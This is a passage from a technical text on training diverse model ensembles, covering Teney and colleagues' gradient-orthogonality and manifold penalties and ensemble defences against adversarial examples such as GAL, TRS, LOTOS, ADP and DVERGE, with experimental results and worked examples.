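For the 2022 experiment, Teney and colleagues shrank the collages to 16 by 16 pixels and used small networks with no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. With the squared-cosine penalty, eight networks scored 63.0%, barely more than the 62.5% from ordinary training. The best of the eight reached 51.5% on clothing, 50.4% on house numbers and 50.2% on vehicles. So the penalty made the gradients differ, but all eight networks still relied on the digit.

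The plotted gradients show that each network was sensitive to one pixel or a few, while the rest of the image had almost no effect. Teney and colleagues call these solutions trivial and "akin to adversarial examples". They report that, with the penalty alone, they needed far more than 32 networks before any used a tile other than the digit.

Each tile in the 256-pixel collage has 64 pixels. A pixel in the middle of the MNIST tile is usually bright in a 1 and dark in a 0, and several other pixels also help to distinguish the digits. If one network uses only pixel *i* and another uses only pixel *j*, their gradients have no nonzero entry in common and are exactly orthogonal. In principle, 64 networks could each use a different pixel of the MNIST tile without incurring a penalty.

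These networks differ in how they respond to changes that move an image off the manifold of natural images. Pixels *i* and *j* both depend on the digit, so in natural images they tend to change together. Making the networks disagree requires brightening one pixel and leaving the other dark, which seldom happens in handwritten digits. In the simplest case, natural images lie on the line *x*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ. The networks' gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but their projections onto this line are both (½, ½).

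The comparison with adversarial examples is an analogy, since Teney and colleagues did not attack the networks and a bright pixel in the middle of a digit is easy to see. Both phenomena involve sensitivity to a change that natural images do not undergo. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that off-manifold differences satisfy a gradient penalty, but little evidence about faint patterns, which do vary in natural images. The published gradient plots cover one randomly chosen test image, but the accuracies support the same conclusion for the whole set of eight.

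An earlier failure supports the same reading. Before Teney and colleagues trained their models in parallel, they trained them one after another, penalizing each one for resembling the earlier ones. They recall in an appendix to the 2021 paper that each new model would use another pixel of the MNIST digit and never a completely different part of the image, even when they trained a very large number of models. Parallel training worked better. Their intuitive explanation is that a model trained in sequence only has to differ slightly from the last one, whereas parallel training pushes all the models apart at once.

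### What many models achieve without a manifold

The plain penalty does eventually find the other tiles. The table gives the main results from 2022, as the accuracy of the best model on each test set, in per cent:

| Training | Models | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
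| Dot product | 8 | 99.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Dot product | 128 | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Squared cosine and manifold constraint | 8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| The same, after fine-tuning and combination | 8 | 99.9 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 68.5 | 85.4 |
| Upper bound | | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

Luck alone cannot explain these numbers, even though they come from picking the best of 1,024 models. If every model had a true accuracy of 50% on a test set of about 10,000 collages, the best would probably score between 51% and 52%. The plain penalty therefore led some models to use the clothing and the vehicles, which ordinary training never did.

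The plain dot-product penalty doesn't prevent a model from learning a meaningful feature, and it requires no knowledge of the manifold. With 128 models, it even beats the manifold constraint with eight models, by 79.2% to 76.2%, and nearly all of that advantage comes from the clothing tile. But it favours meaningful features so weakly that one has to train a great many models to get a few good ones, and then find those few among the rest.

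The squared cosine also doesn't rise much as models are added. Among 1,024 gradients with 256 entries each, not every pair can be orthogonal, but the mean squared cosine can still be as low as 0.003. Adding models therefore does little to increase the penalty for relying on single pixels. The dot product gave better results with fewer models. One possible reason is that models can lower a dot product by shrinking their gradients as well as by changing their direction, and Teney and colleagues note that their penalty can have this side effect. In 2022 they found that the dot product also worked better on features from a pretrained network, but said they did not know why.

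How badly small ensembles fail when their gradients must be orthogonal also depends on the details of the set-up. In 2021, eight models with the dot-product penalty averaged 73.7% and 96 models averaged 78.5%, but the 2022 paper reports only 64.2% for eight. Between the two papers, Teney and colleagues changed how they shrank the images. The original method kept one pixel from each small block, while the new one blended neighbouring pixels, which makes images smoother and, they argue, closer to a natural manifold. They also adjusted the contrast, added slight noise to the darkest pixels, and used a network with a single hidden layer of eight units instead of two layers of 16. Any of these changes might have made the plain penalty less effective.

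The 2021 paper also contains gradient plots in which each model seems to specialise in a region of the collage. The models in those plots were given images shrunk by a factor of 16, which leaves only four pixels per tile, so the plots would look much the same whether a model used a single pixel or a region.

### Penalising gradients that leave the manifold

To rule out single pixels, Teney and colleagues add another term to the loss. For each training image *x*, they project a model's gradient onto an approximation of the manifold and penalise the distance between the gradient and its projection:

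‖proj(*x*, ∇*f*(*x*)) − ∇*f*(*x*)‖²

In the example with three inputs, projection sets the third entry to zero, so a model with gradient (1, 0, *c*) incurs a penalty of *c*². The pair that used *x*₃ to make its gradients orthogonal is therefore penalized. Both penalties can be zero only if the models differ in *x*₁ and *x*₂, for instance with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The second of these models predicts the label only if *x*₂ does.

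They had also tried Ross and colleagues' remedy of comparing only the projected gradients, but it failed in early experiments because the networks were hard to train. A penalty on the distance is less strict and tolerates a partly wrong approximation of the manifold.

Teney and colleagues approximate the manifold in two ways. The first, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps a chosen number of them. For the collages, 24 directions cover about 85% of the variation. This method treats the manifold as flat. The second uses a variational autoencoder, which can follow a curved manifold. This network compresses an image into a few numbers, here 24, and reconstructs the image from them. It poorly reconstructs anything that does not resemble its training data. To project a gradient, they replace each of the autoencoder's layers with its linear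 approximation at *x*, then pass the gradient through these layers. For the linear approximation, they drop the constant terms, keep only the units that *x* activates, and multiply by the slope of the output function.

With eight models, the flat approximation averaged 72.3% and the autoencoder 76.2%, compared with 63.0% for the squared cosine alone. The plots now highlighted whole regions of the image instead of isolated pixels, although nothing in the networks encoded which pixels were neighbours. Four models were enough to do well on all four test sets. The results got worse with more than 24 models. A separate method had estimated that the manifold has about 24 dimensions, and no more than 24 gradients can be orthogonal to one another in a 24-dimensional space.

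The approximation needs unlabelled images, and the choice of images matters. In the training collages, all four tiles change class together, so a combination such as a truck next to a pullover occurs only in the test sets. A manifold learned from the training images alone might exclude changes of class in a single tile, and so discourage the distinctions that the models should learn. Teney and colleagues therefore used the training and test images together, without their labels. In general, they recommend using data similar to what is expected after training. Needing such data is a drawback, and using test images makes the comparison in the table uneven, because the plain penalty used none.

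How much the constraint excludes faint patterns depends on how the manifold is approximated. A perfect model of the manifold would permit them, but principal component analysis keeps the largest variations and discards the smallest. Keeping 24 of 256 directions discards 15% of the variation, which would probably include both faint patterns and small but meaningful details.

The rise from 76.2% to 85.4% came from a second stage of training. After the first round, Teney and colleagues turned off both penalties and trained each model further on masked images. Each model's images kept only the pixels where its gradient was larger than every other model's, and random values from other images filled the rest. The masks kept the models different while each was trained to be as accurate as possible. This raised the average to 84.8%. They then merged the masks of the best models, trained a new model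 on the pixels the merged mask left visible, and repeated this up to three times.

The paper reports these extra steps only for models trained with the manifold constraint, so we can't tell how much masking would have helped the 128 models with the dot-product penalty. The fair comparison for the constraint's effect is therefore 63.0% with 76.2%, though the additional images may also contribute to the difference.

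### Tissue slides from other hospitals

Camelyon17 is a harder test than the collages, which are artificial and show their four concepts in four separate places. It contains microscope images of tissue that a model must classify as tumour or normal, and the test images come from hospitals that contributed no training images. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on the last-layer output of a network that others had already trained, which describes each image by 1,024 numbers, instead of on pixels. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, and in this simpler setting the direct projection by Ross and colleagues worked.

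| Training | Accuracy of the best classifier at the test hospitals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4% |
| Squared cosine | 74.6% |
| Squared cosine after projection by principal components | 81.6% |
| The same, after fine-tuning and combination | 82.5% |

The plain penalty helps noticeably here, unlike on the collages. Part of the gain comes from counting only the best classifier's score, which a wider spread raises even if the average does not improve. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same 1,024 numbers were almost identical, while penalised ones scored both above and below them. Projection raised the best score much further with the same number of classifiers, so it did more than add variety.

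These figures also come from a favourable case. Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten pretrained networks, and the table shows only the first. Averaged over all ten, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with the plain penalty, 6.0 with projection and 6.8 after the final steps. For one network, the plain penalty lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and the full method raised it by only 0.9. Final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3% across the networks. A classifier can only use information that the pretrained network has preserved, and some of these networks evidently preserved more that was useful elsewhere.

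The gains show that the classifiers differ on real images, but not how they differ. On the collages, each model's tile can be identified. On the tissue slides, nobody asked a pathologist whether the best classifier uses features that pathologists use, or whether the others rely on, say, the colour of a laboratory's stain.

### Choosing the right model

All these scores assume that someone picks the best model for each test set, a practice known as oracle selection. Teney and colleagues do this on purpose, to separate whether a good model exists from how to find it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the scores as an upper bound, and suggests that oracle selection may be justified because engineers often have a few labelled examples from the setting where they will use the model.

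On Camelyon17, a small number of labels from the test hospitals would have been enough to choose a classifier. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test set. But the classifier that did best on the validation set, which comes from other hospitals outside the training data, was typically not the one that did best at the test hospitals. Accuracy at the training hospitals didn't predict accuracy at the test hospitals either.

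The need for labels weakens the case for very large ensembles. A person can plot the gradients of four models and see which one relies on the clothing, but doing this for 1,024 models is hardly practical when most of them use different pixels of the same digit. Finding the useful models then requires labelled examples.

Comparing where models attend can also give a misleading picture of their diversity. In a third experiment, Teney and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about photographs from the GQA dataset and measured how similarly the models ranked the regions of each image. The rank correlation was 0.68 for three ordinary models, 0.57 for models trained with the plain penalty, and 0.59 for models trained with the penalty and the manifold constraint. By this measure, the two penalized sets were about equally diverse. But on the part of the test set with unusual answers,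 the best ordinary model scored 66.5%, the best one with the plain penalty 67.1%, and the best one with the constraint 72.5%. On the full dataset, which isn't limited to yes-or-no questions, training three models with the method no longer improved accuracy.

### One feature in several channels

Most practical systems share their lower layers to save computation, which creates another easy way to satisfy the gradient penalty. Teney and colleagues warn that the penalty cannot be used to train a shared feature extractor, because the extractor could copy the same feature into several of its output channels.

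Suppose two heads both receive the numbers *h*₁ and *h*₂, and training makes both numbers track the colour of the ground. If one head computes *h*₁ and the other *h*₂, their gradients with respect to these numbers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared cosine is 0. The heads still give the same answer for every image, natural or not, because they use two copies of one feature. In this respect they are worse than two networks that use different pixels, which can at least disagree about an unnatural image.

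Teney and colleagues give this as a reason for their design but do not report an experiment in which it happened. They avoid the problem by freezing the extractor before they apply the penalty. Their 2021 paper presents the loss as if training adjusted the extractor and the heads together, but its experiments also used either raw pixels or frozen features. Freezing stops training from making new copies to lower the penalty, but it does not remove copies that the extractor already contains.

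Two other methods can expose a copied feature. The first is to take the gradients with respect to the pixels, where both heads in the example have the same gradient and so receive the full penalty. The second is to compare the heads' answers on unlabelled images, as DivDis and D-BAT do, since copies of one feature always agree.

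## Gradient-alignment penalties as a defence against transferred attacks

Networks that use different pixels of the same digit don't help find a second concept, but they may make an ensemble harder to fool, because perturbing one pixel has no effect on a network that doesn't use it. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used a gradient penalty only for this purpose. Their ensembles did much better against the attacks they tried, but later work showed that one perturbation can still fool members whose gradients point in different directions.

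### The Gradient Alignment Loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi assume an attacker who knows the ensemble's design and training data but cannot see its weights. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes perturbations against it, and relies on them transferring to the ensemble. To fool the ensemble, a perturbation has to fool several members, so it must lie in a direction to which all of those members are vulnerable. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to leave as few of these shared directions as possible.

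Existing ways of measuring a model's vulnerable directions were too slow for training or not differentiable, so they compared the directions of the members' loss gradients instead, much as Ross and colleagues compare the gradients of outputs. They wanted the largest cosine between any pair of members to be low. Gradient descent works slowly on a maximum, which is not smooth, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation called the Gradient Alignment Loss, or GAL:

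GAL = ln Σ exp(cos(∇*J*ᵢ, ∇*J*ⱼ))

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and ∇*J*ᵢ is the gradient of member *i*'s loss with respect to the input. For two members, GAL is the cosine between their gradients. Five members form ten pairs, so GAL is 3.30 if all the gradients point the same way and 2.30 if they are all at right angles. It can't fall below 2.05, because the average cosine between five vectors is never less than −¼. The full training loss is the members' average prediction loss plus λ times GAL, and Kariyappa and Qureshi set λ to 0.5.

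Because GAL does not square the cosine, it rewards gradients that point in opposite directions. It therefore favours the earlier pair *x*₁ + *cx*₃ and *x*₁ − *cx*₃ with a large *c*, although the two models differ only off the manifold. This difference still helps a defender. If an attacker shifts *x*₃ by δ, one output rises by *c*δ and the other falls by *c*δ. Each model is fragile on its own, but their average is *x*₁, which doesn't change. A defender can therefore accept brittle members as long as they don't all fail in the same way.

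The penalty needs a small change to the network. Most image networks use ReLU units, which have zero output and zero slope for any negative input. The loss gradient then contains many zeros, so many of the products that make up the cosine are also zero and pass no training signal. Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on copies of the images with random noise added, so that the penalty would apply near each image as well as at the image itself.

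### What the first tests showed

The main tests used an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker's substitute was another ensemble of five networks with the same design. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 of its range (about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels) at the smaller limit, and by up to 0.09 (about 23 levels) at the larger one, which a person might well notice. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The iterative attack takes ten small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, and "worst" is the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks tested.

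| Training | Natural images | Iterative, 0.03 | Iterative, 0.09 | Worst, 0.03 | Worst, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 67.7 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 79.6 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

The rise from 8.6% to 67.7% is the comparison in the table that favours GAL most. At the larger limit, the GAL ensemble's accuracy was only 11.7% against a variant of the attack that averages the gradients of successive steps. Ensemble adversarial training, which adds images perturbed against a fixed pretrained network to the training set, beat GAL in every column. Combining the two methods worked even better against attack, so the gradient penalty contributed something that the perturbed training images did not.

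Kariyappa and Qureshi also counted how many mutually orthogonal directions would fool a smaller network design, and found fewer of them after GAL training. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes GAL as a method that reduces the dimensionality of the space in which adversarial examples lie. All the attacks came from a substitute model, so the results don't cover an attacker who has the ensemble and can follow its gradients.

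### How members with a low cosine can share a weakness

An attacker who knows the gradients of two ensemble members can attack both with a single step between them. If the gradients are at right angles, a step halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so it has 71% of the effect on each member that an equally long step along that member's own gradient would have. With five gradients at right angles to one another, a step at equal angles to all five still has 45% of that effect on each member.

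When the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in these tests, a right angle between members' gradients may offer no protection. If two members each rely on a different single pixel, much as the small collage ensembles did, the attacker can change both pixels by the full amount, and the attack harms each member exactly as much as if it had targeted that member alone. Kariyappa and Qureshi do not report whether their networks also relied on separate pixels, and the attacker would gain less if the gradients were spread over the whole image.

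A second problem is that the gradient describes the loss only very close to the image. Let *a*, *b* and *w* be distances moved from a training image in three directions, and suppose that the two members' losses change by

*J*₁ = *a* + 50*w*²  and  *J*₂ = *b* + 50*w*²

At the image, the gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. A step of 0.1 along *a* raises the first loss by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, while a step of the same size along *w* raises both by 0.5. After the step along *w*, the gradients are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), with a cosine of 0.99. An attack that takes a single step from the image misses *w* because both gradients are zero in that direction, but one that starts from a slightly shifted image and recomputes the gradient many times will find it.

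The noisy training copies give only limited help with this. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.045 for each pixel value, so it typically moves an image by about 0.045 along any one fixed direction. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image by 1.66 in a single direction. Random noise almost never moves an image that far in the attack's direction.

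### Gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) formalises this concern in theorems. It calls a model β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β times the distance moved. A linear loss has β = 0, and the two losses in the example have β = 100. The paper illustrates the problem with two decision boundaries that are orthogonal almost everywhere but lie very close together. They resemble two staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one running up wherever the other runs across. Because the boundaries are so close, a perturbation that crosses one usually crosses both.

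For an attack that aims at a particular wrong class, the paper proves an upper bound on the probability that both members start out right and both end up giving that class:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on natural images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either member assigns to the attacker's class. The perturbation is at most ε long, no gradient is longer than *B*, and *S* is the highest cosine between the two loss gradients at any input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the effect of moving in a direction between the two gradients, so it equals 0.71 when they are at right angles.

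Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 5, ε*B* = 2 and βε² = 0.5. If the gradients are identical, the bound is 40%. Making them orthogonal lowers it to 18%, and making the losses perfectly linear as well lowers it to 13%. If the gradients stay identical but are half as long, the bound is 8%. With these numbers, a defender gains more from shortening the members' gradients than from making them point in different directions.

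The paper also proves a lower bound, roughly of the form *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*′), where *S*′ is the lowest cosine at any input. Some transfer is therefore unavoidable when gradients are very similar, and smoothness tightens the link between gradient similarity and transfer. The two theorems help explain what matters for transfer, but neither certifies a trained ensemble. *S* covers every possible input, while a penalty controls the cosine only at training images. The upper bound also takes ℓ as a minimum over all inputs, so it is useful only if images that really belong to the attacker's class are excluded, because a good model assigns those a loss near zero.

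*TRS* accordingly adds two terms to the training loss for each pair of members:

λₐ |cos(∇ℓ₁(*x*), ∇ℓ₂(*x*))| + λ_b max (‖∇ℓ₁(*x̂*)‖ + ‖∇ℓ₂(*x̂*)‖)

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine because members with opposite gradients would contradict each other near the training image *x*. The maximum in the second term is over all points *x̂* in a small box around *x*, so training searches the box for the point where the gradients are longest and penalises their length there. This should also keep the gradients from changing quickly.

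The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full access to the ensemble. The method in the third row penalises gradient length only at the training images.

| Training | One step, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Cosine term only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine term and gradient length at the image | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
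| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The cosine term alone beats the full method against a single-step attack, but fails on every image against a 50-step attack. One would expect this from an ensemble that is well protected at the training images but poorly protected a short distance away. A good gradient score is therefore no evidence of robustness, even when the defender measures it correctly. *TRS* reports that the members of a GAL ensemble are still fooled by many of the same attacks, and attributes this to the lack of a smoothness term.

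The ensembles ranked similarly under transferred attacks. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.06, the TRS ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble tested, including GAL, kept less than 6%. The test counted an image as lost if any of 18 attacks on it succeeded. This stricter count probably explains some of the difference from Kariyappa and Qureshi's results, which are reported separately for each attack.

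### Smoother members share more attacks

The theorems in *TRS* concern the probability that both members fail. This probability falls if the first member becomes harder to fool, even if the two members remain just as similar. Suppose an attack on one member fools it on 80 of 100 images, and 40 of those 80 perturbed images also fool the second. After smoothing, the attack fools the first member on 30 images, and 24 of these also fool the second. The number of shared failures has dropped from 40 to 24, but the share of successful attacks that transfer has risen from 50% to 80%.

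Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, measured this share in ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks, and it did rise. They restricted how much each layer could stretch its input in order to control each network's Lipschitz constant, a limit *L* such that the output changes by at most *L* times the distance the input moves. As they tightened the restriction, each network withstood more attacks, but a larger share of the successful ones transferred to the other two.

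Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain this with an inequality. If both losses have Lipschitz constant *L*, a perturbation of length ε can change each loss by at most *L*ε. The gap between the two losses on a perturbed image is therefore at most 2*L*ε plus their gap on the natural image. A smaller *L* lowers this limit, so smoother members must respond more alike. This does not prove that more attacks transfer, because the two losses can stay close by both staying low. The paper calls the link between smoothness and transfer a conjecture and bases it on the experiment.

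The drawback of restricting the networks is that adding more of them helps little. Against transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 26.2% with one restricted network, 26.4% with three and 27.5% with nine. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose a remedy called LOTOS, which works on the layers instead of the input gradients. Its training loss penalises a layer for responding strongly to the direction that the corresponding layer in another member stretches most. This penalty raised accuracy to 32.2% for three networks and 45.1% for nine.

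*TRS* defines smoothness by how fast the gradient changes, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues define it by how fast the output changes. The difference is smaller in practice, because the term that TRS adds to the loss penalises the length of the gradient, which determines how fast the output changes. TRS members therefore probably become more alike for the same reason.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks with TRS, and its accuracy under transferred attack was 30.8%. This rose to 35.9% when they also restricted the layers and to 41.5% when they added their own penalty, while accuracy on natural images fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. An ordinary ensemble scored 30.3% in what seems to be the same kind of test, which would mean that TRS alone barely helped. However, they did not tune TRS from its default settings.

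In his dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny calls smoothness a "double-edged sword" for ensembles. The dissertation is mainly about making a trained model forget part of its data, and for that he wants adversarial examples to transfer from the original model to one retrained without that data. Defences still combine diversity with smoothness. *CEAR* (2026) trains members to differ and to have smooth decision boundaries, and evaluates them by certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the method guarantees that no perturbation up to a given size can change the answer.

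### Differing only in the wrong answers

A defender can also compare the members' outputs instead of their gradients. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, with a penalty called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). They diversified only the probabilities that members assign to the wrong classes, which are the classes an attacker could try to produce, because disagreement about the right answer would reduce accuracy.

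For each training image, ADP drops the true class from every member's list of probabilities and scales what remains to length 1. It then computes the determinant of the matrix of dot products between these lists. The determinant is 1 if the lists are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are the same. The training loss is

Σ (prediction loss of each member) − α *H* − β ln(determinant)

where *H* is the entropy of the members' average prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. The entropy term is necessary. Without it, each member would do best by giving the true class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for the wrong classes and makes their diversity irrelevant.

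Pang and colleagues derive the ideal solution when the number of members divides the number of wrong classes. With three members, ten classes and their setting of α = 2, their equation implies that each member assigns a probability of about 59% to the true class and about 14% to each of three wrong classes. No wrong class gets probability from more than one member. For a picture of a dog, one member might split the remaining probability among car, frog and ship, and another among plane, truck and cat.

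Members could reach this ideal without differing in any feature. Suppose all three contain the same dog detector, and each pairs it with its own fixed list of three runner-up classes. The penalty would be at its minimum, but a perturbation that makes the shared detector output "cat" would fool all three. In this respect, ADP is even easier to satisfy than a gradient penalty, which at least requires members to respond differently to some change in the input. Although the ADP objective doesn't require members to use different features, Pang and colleagues found that their networks' last-layer features looked more different after ADP training, so the networks did not simply copy one another.

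In the original tests, three ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker with full access could change each pixel value by 0.01, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. They were also slightly more accurate on natural images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later got around ADP and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The original attacks on ADP had stopped before they converged, and longer, more varied attacks of the same size reduced its accuracy to zero.

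Tramèr and colleagues had been suspicious because the reported accuracy at a somewhat larger perturbation size exceeded that of an adversarially trained network. They add that their result concerns the evaluations, and that some version of these techniques may still improve robustness. They did not test GAL, but several of the iterative attacks in Kariyappa and Qureshi's paper also took only ten steps, so the figures in that paper deserve similar caution.

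### When errors are independent

The hope behind all these penalties is that an attack will seldom fool most of the members together. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025, work out what this would achieve. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose an odd number *k* of these models decide by majority vote, an attack fools each with a probability of at most *p*, which is below ½, and their failures are independent. Then the probability that the attack fools the vote is at most

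(2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))ᵏ

For *p* = 0.3 and five members, the bound is a weak 65%, while a direct count gives 16%. With 51 members, the bound falls to about 1%, so the vote can be very reliable even if every member is quite easy to fool.

The first bound relies mostly on members failing independently. Hsu and colleagues prove a second bound for members whose failures have a correlation of up to ρ. With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, this bound never falls below 51%, however many members vote. An actual ensemble may do better than the bound, but there is no longer a guarantee that adding members will help. Failures are likely to be correlated because some images are hard for every model, and because an attacker who knows several members will look for perturbations that fool them together, as Kariyappa and Qureshi's attacker does with the substitute ensemble.

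A low cosine would be a sufficient defence if the models were linear and the attacker targeted only one of them. Hsu and colleagues show that an attack of length η on the best linear model lowers another model's margin, its score in favour of the correct class, by the product of η, the length of that model's weight vector and the cosine between the two models' weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, the attack has no effect on the second model. Their experiments mostly use small decision trees on tabular data such as credit records. Trees that disagreed more often with the attacked tree on natural data tended to be more accurate on the attacked data, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. Deep networks on images have curved losses and thousands of inputs, so neither result applies to them directly.

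Independent failures would be enough for a defender, but they would not show that the members had learned different concepts. Classifiers that all use the visible animal, but each combine it with different faint patterns, might fail independently under attack and still all label a cow on sand as "cow".

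## DVERGE: giving each model different vulnerabilities

Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed *DVERGE* to build an ensemble whose members share visible features but each also use different faint patterns. They make images containing the faint patterns one member relies on, then train the other members to classify those images correctly despite those patterns. They use this training instead of comparing gradients. The results show how well training can divide non-robust features among networks while keeping them accurate.

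### Copying a member's features into another image

The method starts from two training images, a target *x* with label *y* and an unrelated source *x*ₛ with label *y*ₛ. For member *i* and one of its layers, *l*, the distilled image is

*x*′ᵢ = the *z* that minimises ‖*f*ᵢˡ(*z*) − *f*ᵢˡ(*x*)‖², with every value of *z* within ε of *x*ₛ

where *f*ᵢˡ(*z*) is the list of numbers that layer *l* computes for *z*, before the activation function. The distilled image looks like the source, but the member's layer responds to it almost as it would to the target. The search takes ten gradient steps.

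Yang and colleagues use nearly the same procedure as the earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, but they give the adjusted image the source's label instead of the target's, so that a network learns not to be misled by the faint patterns.

To measure how much two members' weaknesses differ, Yang and colleagues show each member the images distilled from the other:

*d*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) = ½ E[*L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*) + *L*ⱼ(*x*′ᵢ, *y*)]

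*L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that member *i* assigns to the target's label, and the average is over random pairs of images and random layers. If member *i* assigns that label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and member *i* evidently responds to the same patterns as member *j*. If the probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6.

One could train the members to make *d* as large as possible, but *d* has no upper limit. Lowering the probability from 1% to one in a million raises the loss from 4.6 to 13.8, although it makes no practical difference to the prediction. A member could go on collecting this reward forever while its errors on natural images grew, and Yang and colleagues warn that training might diverge. They therefore train each member to give the right answer on the other members' images, instead of merely avoiding the wrong one. Member *i* minimises

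Σ E[*L*ᵢ(*x*′ⱼ, *y*ₛ)], summed over all other members *j*

This loss can't fall below zero, but it still separates the members. A member that gives the visible class a probability of 95% has at most 5% left for the target's class, so its loss on that class is at least 3.0.

The final version has no separate term for natural images. A distilled image is close to its source, so a member that classifies the distilled image correctly will usually classify the source correctly too. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, point out that when the source and target happen to belong to the same class, the distilled image is just another example similar to a natural one.

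### One training step with two members

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train every member in the ordinary way on natural images.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, choose a layer at random.
3. For each batch of target images, draw a batch of source images and distil a set of images from every member.
4. Update the members in turn. Each takes one gradient step on the images distilled from all the others, with the source labels.

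Suppose the ensemble has two members, A and B, and the target image is a ship while the source image is a dog. With ε = 0.07, each pixel value can change by at most about 18 of the usual 256 brightness levels. The first distilled image looks like a slightly grainy photo of the dog but contains the features that A's chosen layer detects in the ship. The second shows the same dog but contains the features that B's layer detects in the ship.

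B then trains on the first image and A on the second, both with the label "dog". If B uses some of the same ship patterns as A, it will be more likely to predict "ship", and the gradient step will reduce its reliance on those patterns. But A never trains on the image distilled from A, so it can keep a pattern that B does not use.

The members' vulnerabilities overlap heavily before this training begins. Yang and colleagues distilled images from one ordinary network and showed them to another. With ε = 0.07, the second network's average loss on the visible class was 4.74, equivalent to assigning that class a probability of 0.9%.

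### Two ways to lower the loss

A member can classify the other members' images correctly by relying on robust features, which distillation can hardly change, or on non-robust features that the other members do not use. Yang and colleagues allow the second solution, writing that the loss is low if a member "utilizes a different set of features from other sub-models, including non-robust features".

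The earlier example with brightness *v* and two faint patterns, *u* and *w*, shows why the second solution can be better. Suppose A uses *v* + 100*u*, and take a typical source image from the negative class, with *v* = −1 and *u* = *w* = −0.01. Distillation raises *u* by 0.04, which moves A's score from −2 to +2 and reverses its answer. B's loss on this image depends on what B uses:

| Features B uses | B's score | B's loss on the visible class |
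|---|---|---|
| *v* + 100*u*, the same as A | +2 | 4.02 |
| *v* alone | −1 | 0.13 |
| *v* + 100*w* | −2 | 0.02 |

The losses are calculated assuming that B turns its score into the best possible probability for the features it uses. Relying on brightness alone is safe, but the second faint pattern gives B extra evidence that A's image does not change. B therefore gets the lowest loss by also using that pattern, which makes it just as fragile as A, but to changes in a different pattern.

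Adversarial training rules this solution out by training each network on attacks against itself, but this lowers accuracy on natural images, which Yang and colleagues want to avoid. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, which uses fixed networks, DVERGE keeps training all its members, so every pair grows more different.

### How few attacks transfer

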